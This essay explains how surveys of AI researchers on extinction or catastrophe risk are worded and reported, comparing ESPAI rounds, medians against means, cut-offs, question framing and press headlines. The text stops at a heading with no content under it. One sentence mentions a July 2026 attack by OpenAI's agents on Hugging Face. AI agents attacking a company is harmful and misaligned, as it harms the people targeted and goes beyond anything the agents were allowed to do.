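# "One in three", "many" or "most are not": how the share of AI researchers alarmed about catastrophe is worded

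## The surveys behind the claim

Since 2016 several groups have surveyed AI researchers about where the technology may lead, and some have asked about the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or does harm on a comparable scale. These surveys collect hundreds or thousands of answers, but the public usually hears only one figure, the share of researchers who gave a worrying answer.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. A journalist could use that figure to support "more than one in three researchers", "over a third", "many researchers" or "most researchers are not worried". The last is the hardest to defend, because about a third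 of the 62% who gave less than 10% still put the chance at 5% or higher.

The *alarmed share* is the percentage of surveyed researchers whose answer passes a stated *cut-off*, here a probability of 10%.

Experiments can test whether the four wordings leave a reader with the same belief. Psychologists have tested whether people judge a thing differently when it is described by its larger or its smaller part, what amount they understand by "many", whether "1 in 3" sounds like more than "33%", and how far being told that experts agree shifts opinion. Those experiments only help a reader who knows which survey question the AI researchers were answering.

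### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Many versions of the claim go back to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page for the newest round, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

In these surveys, an "AI researcher" is someone with a recent paper at a leading venue. In 2022 AI Impacts drew its list from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to people who had published in any of the six during the previous year. That rule includes a doctoral student with one accepted paper but excludes engineers at companies that have stopped publishing, even those who work closely with the newest systems.

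The survey covers the worst case in two ways. The first is a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that such machines will exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

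The second route is more direct. Each respondent also gets one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three differ in the cause or the period they name:

- The broad version names "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no time limit.
- The control version names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", again with no time limit.
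- The century version repeats the broad one but adds "within the next 100 years".

The century version was new in 2023, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that nearly all the other questions match those of the earlier rounds. All three versions cover both extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so a headline that mentions only "extinction" is narrower than the question behind it.

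### Median, mean and share

Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are in order, here 5%. The *mean*, which most people call the average, is the sum of the answers divided by five, here 16%. The *share* at a cut-off of 10% is the proportion of researchers who answered 10% or more, here two out of five, or 40%.

The mean, the median and the share respond to different changes. If the last researcher's estimate rises from 62% to 100%, the mean rises to almost 24% while the median and the share stay the same. If the middle researcher's estimate rises from 5% to 10%, the median doubles and the share rises to 60%, but the mean rises by only one point. An alarmed share of 40% means that 40% of the researchers are alarmed, not that the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Some of those researchers may put the chance at 10% and others at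 90%.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first ESPAI round, gives median probabilities of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% for five kinds of impact, the last being extremely bad. These add up to 80%, although each respondent was dividing up 100%. Means would have added up to 100%, but medians need not, because the median for each kind of impact can come from a different respondent.

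### What the 2023 round found

The real 2023 answers look much like the made-up five. The broad version (1,321 people) had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The century version (655 people) had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. The control version (661 people) had the highest figures, a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The general question also had a median of 5%, but its mean was only 9%. A minority with very high answers pulls the means up, and quoting "16%" without the 5% leaves that out.

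At a cut-off of 10%, the alarmed share was 38% on the general question and between 41.2% and 51.4% on the direct ones. The 51.4% must belong to the control version, the only one with a median of 10%, which means at least half its answers were 10% or more. AI Impacts summarized the range on its blog as "a third to a half of participants", so "a third" is the bottom of the range, rounded down.

The wording of the threshold varies even within the source paper. Grace and colleagues write "at least a 10% chance" in their abstract, "greater than 10%" in their passage on extinction, and "10% or higher" in the caption of the matching chart. People who answer in round numbers often answer exactly 10%, so including or excluding that answer could give quite different shares.

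The peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025 and kept the range of 38% to 51%. Its data, like those from 2016 and 2022, record past opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the alarmed share on the general question fell from 48% to 38%, while the means and medians on the two direct questions asked in both rounds hardly changed.

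### How the question moves the answer

A *frame* is one of several ways to word the same question or result. Frames matter both when researchers answer a survey and when the public reads the result.

AI Impacts expected the wording of a question to affect the answers and built a check for this into the survey. Half the respondents estimated the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year, and the other half estimated the year by which that chance would reach a given level. For a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers implied 34 years and the second group's implied 17.

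The extinction questions have a similar problem. Extinction through loss of control over AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be likelier than all the ways together. Yet the question about loss of control drew higher answers than the broad question in both 2022, when the means were 20.5% and 15.7%, and 2023. Different people answered the two questions, so chance could account for some of the gap, but in 2023 the difference between the means was more than two and a half times its standard error. A likely reason is that a named mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture. The most alarming share from 2023 comes from the question that should logically have drawn lower answers.

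Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question can greatly change the answers. They cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. The low estimates came after graduates saw a list of example odds for other rare events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers than most graduates, which may make their answers somewhat less sensitive to wording.

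Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, objects to the extinction questions altogether. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that questions of this form push the idea of an existential threat onto respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods offers a partial reply. It says that every respondent who finished the survey was asked about the subject in two ways, across four precise questions, and that the four gave similar medians. That is good evidence that the median of about 5% does not depend on one choice of words. It is weaker evidence against Dietterich's objection, because all four questions mention extinction. Finding out what researchers bring up when nobody mentions extinction requires a different kind of survey.

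### The 2024 round

AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 people replied, about 10%, compared with 15% in the 2023 survey. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. AI Impacts warns that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the fullest press account of the survey.

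Answers to the broad version had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. The 1,489 pooled answers to all three direct questions had a mean of 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The Czech technology site SMARTmania gives the same mean (rounded to 18%), median and number of answers in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

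The 38% from 2023 cannot be compared directly with the later 51%, because the 38% comes from the general question and the 51% from the three direct questions pooled. The published figures for 2023 imply that pooling the same three questions would have given a share between 44% and 48%. The like-for-like rise is therefore three to seven points, rather than thirteen.

The median on the broad version doubled from 5% to 10%, which also sounds like a bigger change than it was. When people favour round numbers, the median stays at 5% until slightly more than half the answers are 10% or above, then jumps to 10%, so a small shift near the middle is enough to double it. The mean on the same question rose by about two points.

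Even these answers predate the events of 2026, including the July attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which SMARTmania recounts in the same article. How researchers would answer today is unknown.

### Surveys that asked something else

A 2022 survey asked researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, whether they agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. The share who agreed was 36%, which Improve the News' *Survey* retold as "one-third of researchers". This figure is close to the 38% from ESPAI only by coincidence, because the two surveys asked different questions. The word "plausibly" sets no probability, so a respondent who thought the chance was one in a hundred could agree, as could one who thought it was one in two. Most people would also consider nuclear war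 on that scale a smaller disaster than extinction.

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Karanam, who works at the university, says the team tried to sort the replies by automated methods before coding them by hand. Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This survey comes closest to answering Dietterich, since the question didn't mention extinction. But it has a bias of its own, because it allows only one top worry. A researcher who puts extinction second, behind deepfakes, counts the same as one who finds the idea silly.

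Later studies have defined catastrophe differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual, and that five still did with pragmatic safeguards. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than 100 billion dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* instead uses the death of 10% of the world's population, which is about 800 times that number of deaths. A 10% chance of catastrophe can therefore refer to very different disasters.

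Other surveys ask what should be done. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. ESPAI's 2024 respondents were more divided on which pace of progress would make them most hopeful, with 34% choosing slower, 34% faster and 29% the current pace. Small polls are also imprecise. Even in a random sample of a hundred people, a share near one half is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

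| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Headline figure | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESPAI 2016 (history) | 352 authors of AI papers | Long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence | Median of 5% for "extremely bad" | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* |
| ESPAI, June to August 2022 (history) | 738 authors, two venues | The same, plus two direct questions on extinction or disempowerment | 48% gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | Grace and colleagues |
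| ESPAI, October 2023 (history) | 2,778 authors, six venues | The same, plus the century version | 38% to 51% gave at least 10% | Grace and colleagues |
| ESPAI, December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 authors, six venues | Three direct questions, pooled | 51% gave at least 10% | Portfolio |
| Language-processing survey, 2022 (history) | Researchers in natural-language processing | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war? | 36% agreed | Improve the News |
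| University College London, published 2025 | Over 4,000 researchers in 90+ countries | What worries you most about AI? (open) | About 3% named existential risk | Portfolio |
| Three-round expert study, late 2025 | 272 international AI experts | Probability and severity of 24 risks to 2030 | 18 risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Press report, November 2026 | AI researchers | Pace of frontier AI development | More than half for slowing or stopping | Sandle |

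The 51%, the 36% and the 3% can all be true of the same researchers, though people on both sides of the argument use them as rival estimates of one quantity. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 10% chance, agree that a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war is plausible, and write "disinformation" when asked for the biggest worry. In 2024, 83% of ESPAI's respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

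## From a spread of probabilities to a share of alarmed researchers

Respondents to ESPAI's extinction questions each give a probability. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that answers to the broad version in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. An analyst later labels these answers "alarmed" or "not alarmed" by picking a cut-off.

In a survey with fixed answers, each respondent sets their own threshold for choosing an answer, and nobody can tell afterwards what it was. This applies to the 36% of language-processing researchers who agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, and to the majority for slowing or stopping frontier development that Sandle reported. ESPAI collected numerical probabilities, so anyone who has the responses can change the cut-off and count again.

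### Moving the cut-off

S(c) is the share of researchers who count as alarmed when the cut-off is c, meaning those who give catastrophe a probability of at least c. S(0%) is always 100%, and S(c) falls or stays level as c rises.

Portfolio's account of the 2024 round gives S(10%) as 51% and S(25%) as 26% for the three direct questions pooled. Of the 1,489 answers, then, about 49% were below 10%, about 25% were from 10% to just under 25%, and 26% were 25% or more. "Half of AI researchers" and "one in four AI researchers" are both true of these answers and differ only in the cut-off.

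The choice of cut-off can turn a minority into a majority. In 2023, when asked the general question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence, 38% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and 58% gave it at least 5%. A writer could truthfully report that most researchers see a real chance of an extremely bad outcome, or that most put the chance below 10%.

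The median and the mean also come from this curve. The median is, in effect, the highest cut-off that at least half the answers reach. The broad version's median of 10% in 2024 and the pooled share of 51% were therefore nearly the same finding, so quoting both adds little evidence.

The mean is the area under the curve. In the previous section's made-up example, five researchers answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. All five are at or above every cut-off up to 1%, four up to 2%, three up to 5%, two up to 10% and one up to 62%. Multiplying the width of each stretch by the share of researchers who reach it gives 1 + 0.8 + 1.8 + 2 + 10.4, so the mean is 16%. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the stretch between 10% and 62%, where only one researcher is left.

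The same reasoning gives a rough range for the top quarter's average answer in 2024, when the pooled mean was 18.2%. The 74% of respondents who answered below 25% contributed at most about 11 of those 18 points, even if they all answered near the top of their bands. The other 26% must therefore have averaged at least 27%. If the 74% all answered as low as their bands allow, the top quarter averaged about 60%. "A quarter gave at least 25%" fits either average, though a group averaging 60% is much more alarmed than one averaging 27%.

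### Changing the question

In 2023 the share also moved while the cut-off stayed at 10%, because respondents were answering different questions. Grace and colleagues give these figures:

| Question in 2023 | Gave at least 10% | In everyday words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General question, "extremely bad" outcomes | 38% | More than a third |
| Century version | 41% | Two in five |
| Broad version | 47% | Nearly half |
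| Control version | 51% | Half |

Some of this range reflects a difference in meaning. The broad version has no time limit, so it should draw higher answers than the version limited to the next 100 years, and it did.

The low share on the general question is harder to explain. Its worst category covers every extremely bad outcome, with extinction as an example, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. If anything, both features should raise the answers above those to the broad version, yet the share is nine points lower. The answer format may be the cause. The general question, unlike the direct ones, had respondents divide 100 points among five outcomes, so every point they gave to the worst outcome had to come from the other four.

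### Four percentages that look alike

A percentage in a sentence about researchers and AI risk can measure any of four things:

- a share of researchers
- the probability that a typical researcher gives, usually the median
- a panel's average probability, the mean
- a forecast of what share of a panel will agree with some statement at a later date

The choice between median and mean can greatly change how far apart two groups appear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with the researchers who answered ESPAI's broad version in 2023. Before the event, the audience's median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' 5%. The audience's mean was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The audience was self-selected, so it is no surprise that its answers were higher.

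#### The Delphi study and panel averages

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their answers over several rounds. The published probabilities are averages over the whole panel. The mean chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) for AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, and 16.6% for a competitive race between developers or states.

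These figures do not give the share of experts who were alarmed. The confidence interval describes the uncertainty of the average, and individual experts' estimates may have ranged far more widely. The finding that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophe is a count of risks, so it does not follow that three quarters of the experts, or even half, gave any one of those risks more than 10%. Among the five made-up researchers above, the mean is 16%, but only two gave 10% or more. The study's data are public, so someone could count the experts above 10% for each risk, but that would be a new result.

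The averages don't combine into one number either. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts saw "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm from AI, but the study gave a separate estimate for each risk, the highest being 21.5%. Any consistent overall figure would be at least that high, because the chance that at least one risk leads to catastrophe can't be lower than the chance for the likeliest one.

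#### The LEAP correction and forecasts of agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects experts' forecasts about AI. One of its reports originally gave the average expert's forecast as a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The panelists had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description when asked in 2030, not the probability of the scenario itself.

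A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through why this matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel would correctly call rapid progress "rapid" 90% of the time, and would wrongly call slower progress "rapid" 20% of the time. The chance that the panel's verdict will be "rapid" is then

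0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36.

The expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress but should forecast a 36% chance that the panel's verdict will be rapid progress. The two numbers agree only in special cases, such as when the expert thinks the panel can't be wrong.

LEAP's question was one step further away, because forecasters had to predict the percentage of panelists who would choose "rapid", not give a probability. The best answer to such a question depends on how the organizers score it. If they penalize the square of the error, as LEAP did, a forecaster should give the average of the possible vote shares, weighted by probability, which is about 35% in titotal's example. If they penalize the absolute size of the error, the forecaster should give the vote share in the more likely future, about 20%.

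Few respondents are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one respondent, a skilled forecaster, said afterwards that he had misread it. Some people likely gave their own probability of rapid progress while others forecast the result of a vote, in which case the 23% mixes the two.

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute defended the design. He argued that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can check the forecasts. He also thought it useful to separate a stubborn expert's own opinion from that expert's forecast of what colleagues will say. These are good reasons to ask such a question but weaker reasons to report the result as a probability. titotal suggested asking for both the expert's own probability and a forecast that someone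 can score. Karger added that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this.

The institute corrected the text, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new sentence is accurate, but a hurried reader can still take it to mean that 23% of the panelists now expect rapid progress, a share LEAP's question did not measure.

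### "A third are alarmed" and "two thirds are not worried"

Subtraction seems to turn one of these claims into the other. If a third of researchers are alarmed, the remaining two thirds must be something else, and "not worried" is the obvious name for it. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

- About a third of the respondents gave at least 10%.
- All the other respondents gave less than 10%.
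- Everyone who gave at least 10% is alarmed.
- Everyone who gave less than 10% is not worried.

If all four premises are true, the two claims are equivalent. The premise about the size of the alarmed group is only roughly true of 2023, when the lowest of the four shares was 38%. It is false of the pooled 2024 answers, about half of which were below 10%. The premise that everyone else gave less than 10% is almost exactly true of the general question in 2023, which 2,704 of the 2,778 respondents answered. The other 74 gave no number, so they belong in neither group.

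The main problem is the premise that anyone who gave a probability below 10% is not worried. Each person in that group gave a number, but none said they were not worried, and the published results show a mixed group.

The group below 10% includes people who gave at least 5% and many who gave less than 5% but more than zero. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave a non-zero probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at most 36% gave zero to the extremely bad ones. "Two thirds are not worried" therefore cannot mean that two thirds think an extremely bad outcome won't happen.

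Respondents who give a low probability can still be quite concerned. In the same round, 70% of those asked thought society should give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI. Even if everyone at or above the 10% cut-off was among them, 32% of respondents gave less than 10% and still wanted more such research, or about half of those below the cut-off. This is an estimate, because AI Impacts put the research question to a random part of the sample. Wanting more safety research is a mild form of concern, and the research could be about risks other than extinction, but people who want it are probably worried to some degree.

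In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. They made up about a third of all respondents (48% of 68%), and a headline writer could accurately call this group either "worried" or "hopeful".

ESPAI's questions take a single number, so they don't record how unsure a respondent is. A researcher with no idea who writes 5% looks the same as one who has studied the subject for years and settled on 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so many answers were probably quick guesses. A survey of people could record this doubt by asking for a 90% interval around each estimate, as Kauk did when putting the broad question to 241 language models.

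Some of the researchers not counted as alarmed probably are unalarmed. Of 671 researchers asked in 2023 about people's concerns over future risks from AI, 55% attributed those concerns "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. But the question covered people's concerns in general, and a researcher can think the public is badly misinformed and still have better-informed worries.

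Subtraction does support the statement "62% gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 10% chance". "62% are not alarmed" is also correct if "alarmed" means an answer of 10% or more, but a reader who has not seen that definition will probably take it to mean "not worried". Psychologists have used framing experiments to study the separate question of whether naming the larger group also changes how people feel about the risk.

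### Should 10% count as alarm?

The premise that everyone who gave at least 10% is alarmed also needs checking. The best argument for it is that, with eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives, and people normally take far smaller chances of far smaller disasters seriously.

Some prominent researchers also treat the figure as a reason for alarm. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, as calling a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade not unreasonable and urging caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance above 10% in a post insisting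 that AI "could kill all humans". Both men chose to speak in public, so they are poor evidence of what an anonymous survey respondent means by 10%, but they show that someone can estimate the chance at about 10% and be very alarmed.

The argument from stakes supports lower cut-offs than its users usually want, and it gives no reason to stop at 10%. If the stakes make a 10% chance of extinction alarming, they make 5% and 1% alarming too, since even a 1% chance amounts to an expected 80 million deaths. At a cut-off of 5%, the alarmed share on the 2023 general question rises to 58%.

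Comparison with other forecasters also points to a lower cut-off. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and others in which superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. Those questions left out disempowerment, so the numbers are not strictly comparable with ESPAI's. But someone who takes the superforecasters' figure as normal would consider a researcher who answers 5% very worried.

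There are reasons to set the bar higher, or to drop the word "alarmed". Hinton also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. If he is right, people may often choose 10% as a round number to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The Delphi study also used 10%, which it describes as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold.

The time period also matters. Hinton and Hubinger were talking about roughly the next ten years, whereas the broad version of ESPAI's question has no time limit. A 10% chance is about 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years, but about 0.1% a year if spread over a century. A person could reasonably be frightened by the first and fairly calm about the second, but a 10% cut-off doesn't distinguish between them.

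The 2024 answers also suggest that giving a 10% probability is not the same as being alarmed. While 51% gave at least 10%, only 34% said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. If the two groups of respondents were similar, at least a third of those who gave 10% or more did not choose slower progress. Some of them may have thought that slowing down would be useless or dangerous, so this doesn't prove they were calm, but it does make "alarmed" a risky description of people who gave only a probability.

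A 10% cut-off is a defensible way to identify researchers who think the danger is substantial, but using it to measure how they feel is a guess. Analysts could check that guess against the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose anonymized answers are public. Everyone was asked the general question, and about half the respondents also rated how much concern they thought various scenarios deserved, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. An analyst could compare how many people who gave 10% or more, and how many who gave less, rated that scenario as deserving extreme concern.

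## How headlines and campaigns worded the results

AI Impacts published the 2023 round of its survey in January 2024, and most of the public saw it reported as a single figure. Scientific American described that month's headlines as variations on one theme, that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. This was a reporter's impression, not a count of headlines, and the articles themselves varied more. Working from the same 2,778 responses, writers variously reported that most researchers were worried, that one in twenty were, that the field broadly agreed, and that it was fragmented.

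Some of these descriptions are accurate but selective. Others are literally true but lead readers to believe something the answers don't support, and a few are false. Each group includes both alarming and reassuring wordings.

### Accurate but selective

The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) kept the words "or greater", which other outlets dropped. The article attributed that answer to the majority of respondents and kept the condition that machines must first become smarter than people. That majority matches the 58% who, on the general question, put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. Readers still could not tell that 38% put it at 10% or more.

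The Economist gave more detail in one sentence about a different study, the 2022 forecasting tournament run by Karger and others. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) quotes it: "The median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance to an existential catastrophe". The Economist also defined the catastrophe (fewer than 5,000 survivors), the cause (AI) and the deadline (2100). It did not explain who counted as an AI expert, and the organisers applied the term loosely. AI Impacts mentions that they invited one of its own staff, Zach Stein-Perlman, as an AI expert although he was not one.

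Selection is easiest to see in a small poll by the online publication Cybernews, the one behind Sandle's report that more than half of researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account, gives the fullest figures. Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Among other things, it asked about the pace of frontier development, and how plausible it was that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. All of these sentences fit the results:

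| Possible wording | Answers it counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than half want to slow or stop | "Slow down" plus "suspend temporarily" | 54.9% |
| Almost four in ten want to slow down | "Slow down" alone | 39.2% |
| Nearly two thirds find a major risk plausible | "Very" plus "somewhat" plausible | 63.7% |
| Three in ten find it very plausible | "Very plausible" alone | 30.4% |
| Only 8% find it not at all plausible | "Not at all plausible" | 7.8% |
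| Nearly half expect AI to be good for humanity | "Very good" plus "fairly good" | 48.5% |

Sandle used the first wording, and Playtech put the second in its headline. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* opened with the third, under a headline saying that researchers mostly fear how people use AI. That headline also has support, since 37.9% named human misuse as the greatest danger of the next ten years and 20.4% named misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Further down, Alliancy reported that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, close to the ESPAI shares from 2023.

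"More than half" rests on about 56 people, too few to show that a majority of all AI researchers agree. "Stopping" is stronger than the answer people gave, which both Playtech and Alliancy describe as a temporary suspension. The small number in "only 8%" sounds alarming because it counts the people who dismissed the risk. It is accurate, but it doesn't mean that the other 92% found the risk plausible. The "very", "somewhat" and "not at all" groups add up to 71.5%, so more than a quarter of respondents gave some other answer or none.

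### True, with a misleading implication

In its press release for the 2023 round, AI Impacts gave both the median of 5% and the mean of 16%. It described the mean as nearly one in six and likened it to Russian roulette. The arithmetic is right, since one bullet in six chambers gives a 16.7% chance. But the comparison suggests that a typical researcher puts the risk that high, when the median answer was one in twenty and 53% of those who answered the broad version gave less than 10%.

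The mean of 16% can be defended as the estimate of someone who has no idea which researcher to believe and so gives every answer equal weight. The press release also printed the median, so a careful journalist could have corrected the impression the mean gives, but readers who remember only the revolver comparison cannot.

#### The aeroplane

The best-known campaign wording is based on the 2022 round. In a March 2023 New York Times essay, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to an aeroplane and asked whether readers would board if half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance of a crash that would kill everyone.

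The "half" has a real basis. In 2022 the control version had a median of 10%, so at least half its answers were 10% or higher. On the general question, 48% of answers were that high. The broad version had a median of only 5%. The essay cited a survey of over 700 researchers, but 162 people answered the control version and 149 the broad one. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, published a fact-check of the claim that focused on how few people had answered. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the 162 are a fair sample of all 738 people who took the survey, and the small number matters less than it seems to for generalizing to that group.

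The aeroplane comparison causes more trouble. Engineers know the aeroplane they built and can reason from test results and crash records. Many of the survey's respondents had no part in building the most advanced AI systems, and all of them were guessing about machines that did not exist yet. Grace, who leads the survey, advises treating the answers as rough estimates. The comparison also involves passengers who are about to take off and would all die in a crash, whereas the survey question set no date and covered outcomes that people would survive.

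Harris, Raskin and Harari could reply that the exact share hardly matters, because a sensible person would refuse to board if a tenth of the engineers gave that warning. That is a good argument about stakes. But it works for aeroplanes because passengers have reason to think the engineers know the risk, and the survey can't give readers reason to think the same of AI researchers.

#### Consensus and fragmentation

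Two descriptions of the 2023 round seem to contradict each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably lead to human extinction. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development. It cites the 38% from the general question as part of its evidence for "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* concluded from the same survey that the field has no consensus on the risks and opportunities of AI.

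Scher and colleagues reported the 38% accurately and chose the lowest of the four available shares. They also stated the condition that AI must first outperform people at every task. But 38% is not a consensus, and although they cited a separate source for that word, readers who see the two together may take the percentage as proof of one. The 70% who wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI risks would have been much better evidence, at least for the claim that the threat deserves attention.

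The Decoder's evidence was on the pace of progress, where about 35% of researchers preferred slower development and about 35% preferred faster. Both accounts can be right, because researchers can agree about safety research and still disagree about speed. Gizmodo's writer reported the broad agreement on research and the split on pace in one sentence.

Scher and colleagues also write that many experts think there is "around a 10% chance" of extinction, citing the same survey among others. Their 38% is the share who gave a chance of 10% or more, and those estimates do not cluster around 10%. The slip makes little difference to their argument that governments already guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

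#### Reassurance by ranking

Karanam, reporting the University College London survey for Responsible AI UK, asked in the title whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answered, "Our survey suggests not". The answer was based on the 3.4% of the 3,718 replies to the team's open question that mentioned existential risk.

That number is small, but so are the numbers for other worries. The most common, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6% of replies. Bias appeared in 4.5%, privacy in 4.0% and inequality in 3.8%. The title's reasoning would also imply that AI researchers are not concerned about bias, privacy or inequality, which is implausible. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, which the team coded separately from existential risk although the two overlap. Only 1.4% replied that nothing worried them.

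Karanam's text is more careful than the title. Karanam specifies that 3% were "most worried" about existential risk and warns that the figure does not tell the full story. The survey does support the claim that extinction comes first to mind for very few researchers. In the Cybernews poll, where researchers chose from a list, one in five picked misaligned AI as the greatest danger, which suggests that the format also matters. The polls reached different people, and misalignment covers more than extinction, so the gap can't be attributed to format alone.

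Scientific American's headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is also more reassuring than its article. According to the subheading, the survey "may have been biased", and the article reports what critics suspect without estimating how much lower an unbiased figure would be. One critic, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, partly because the questions named no mechanism by which extinction would happen. His complaint is reasonable, but the version of the question that did name one, loss of control, drew higher answers than the broad version, so fixing the flaw might have led to a more alarming headline.

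Dietterich, the article's main critic, argued that almost any result from these questions could support alarming conclusions. The same results have supported calming conclusions nearly as well. A picture caption in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* refers to "some researchers" who gave extinction through loss of control at least a 10% chance, though the share was 51%.

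### False

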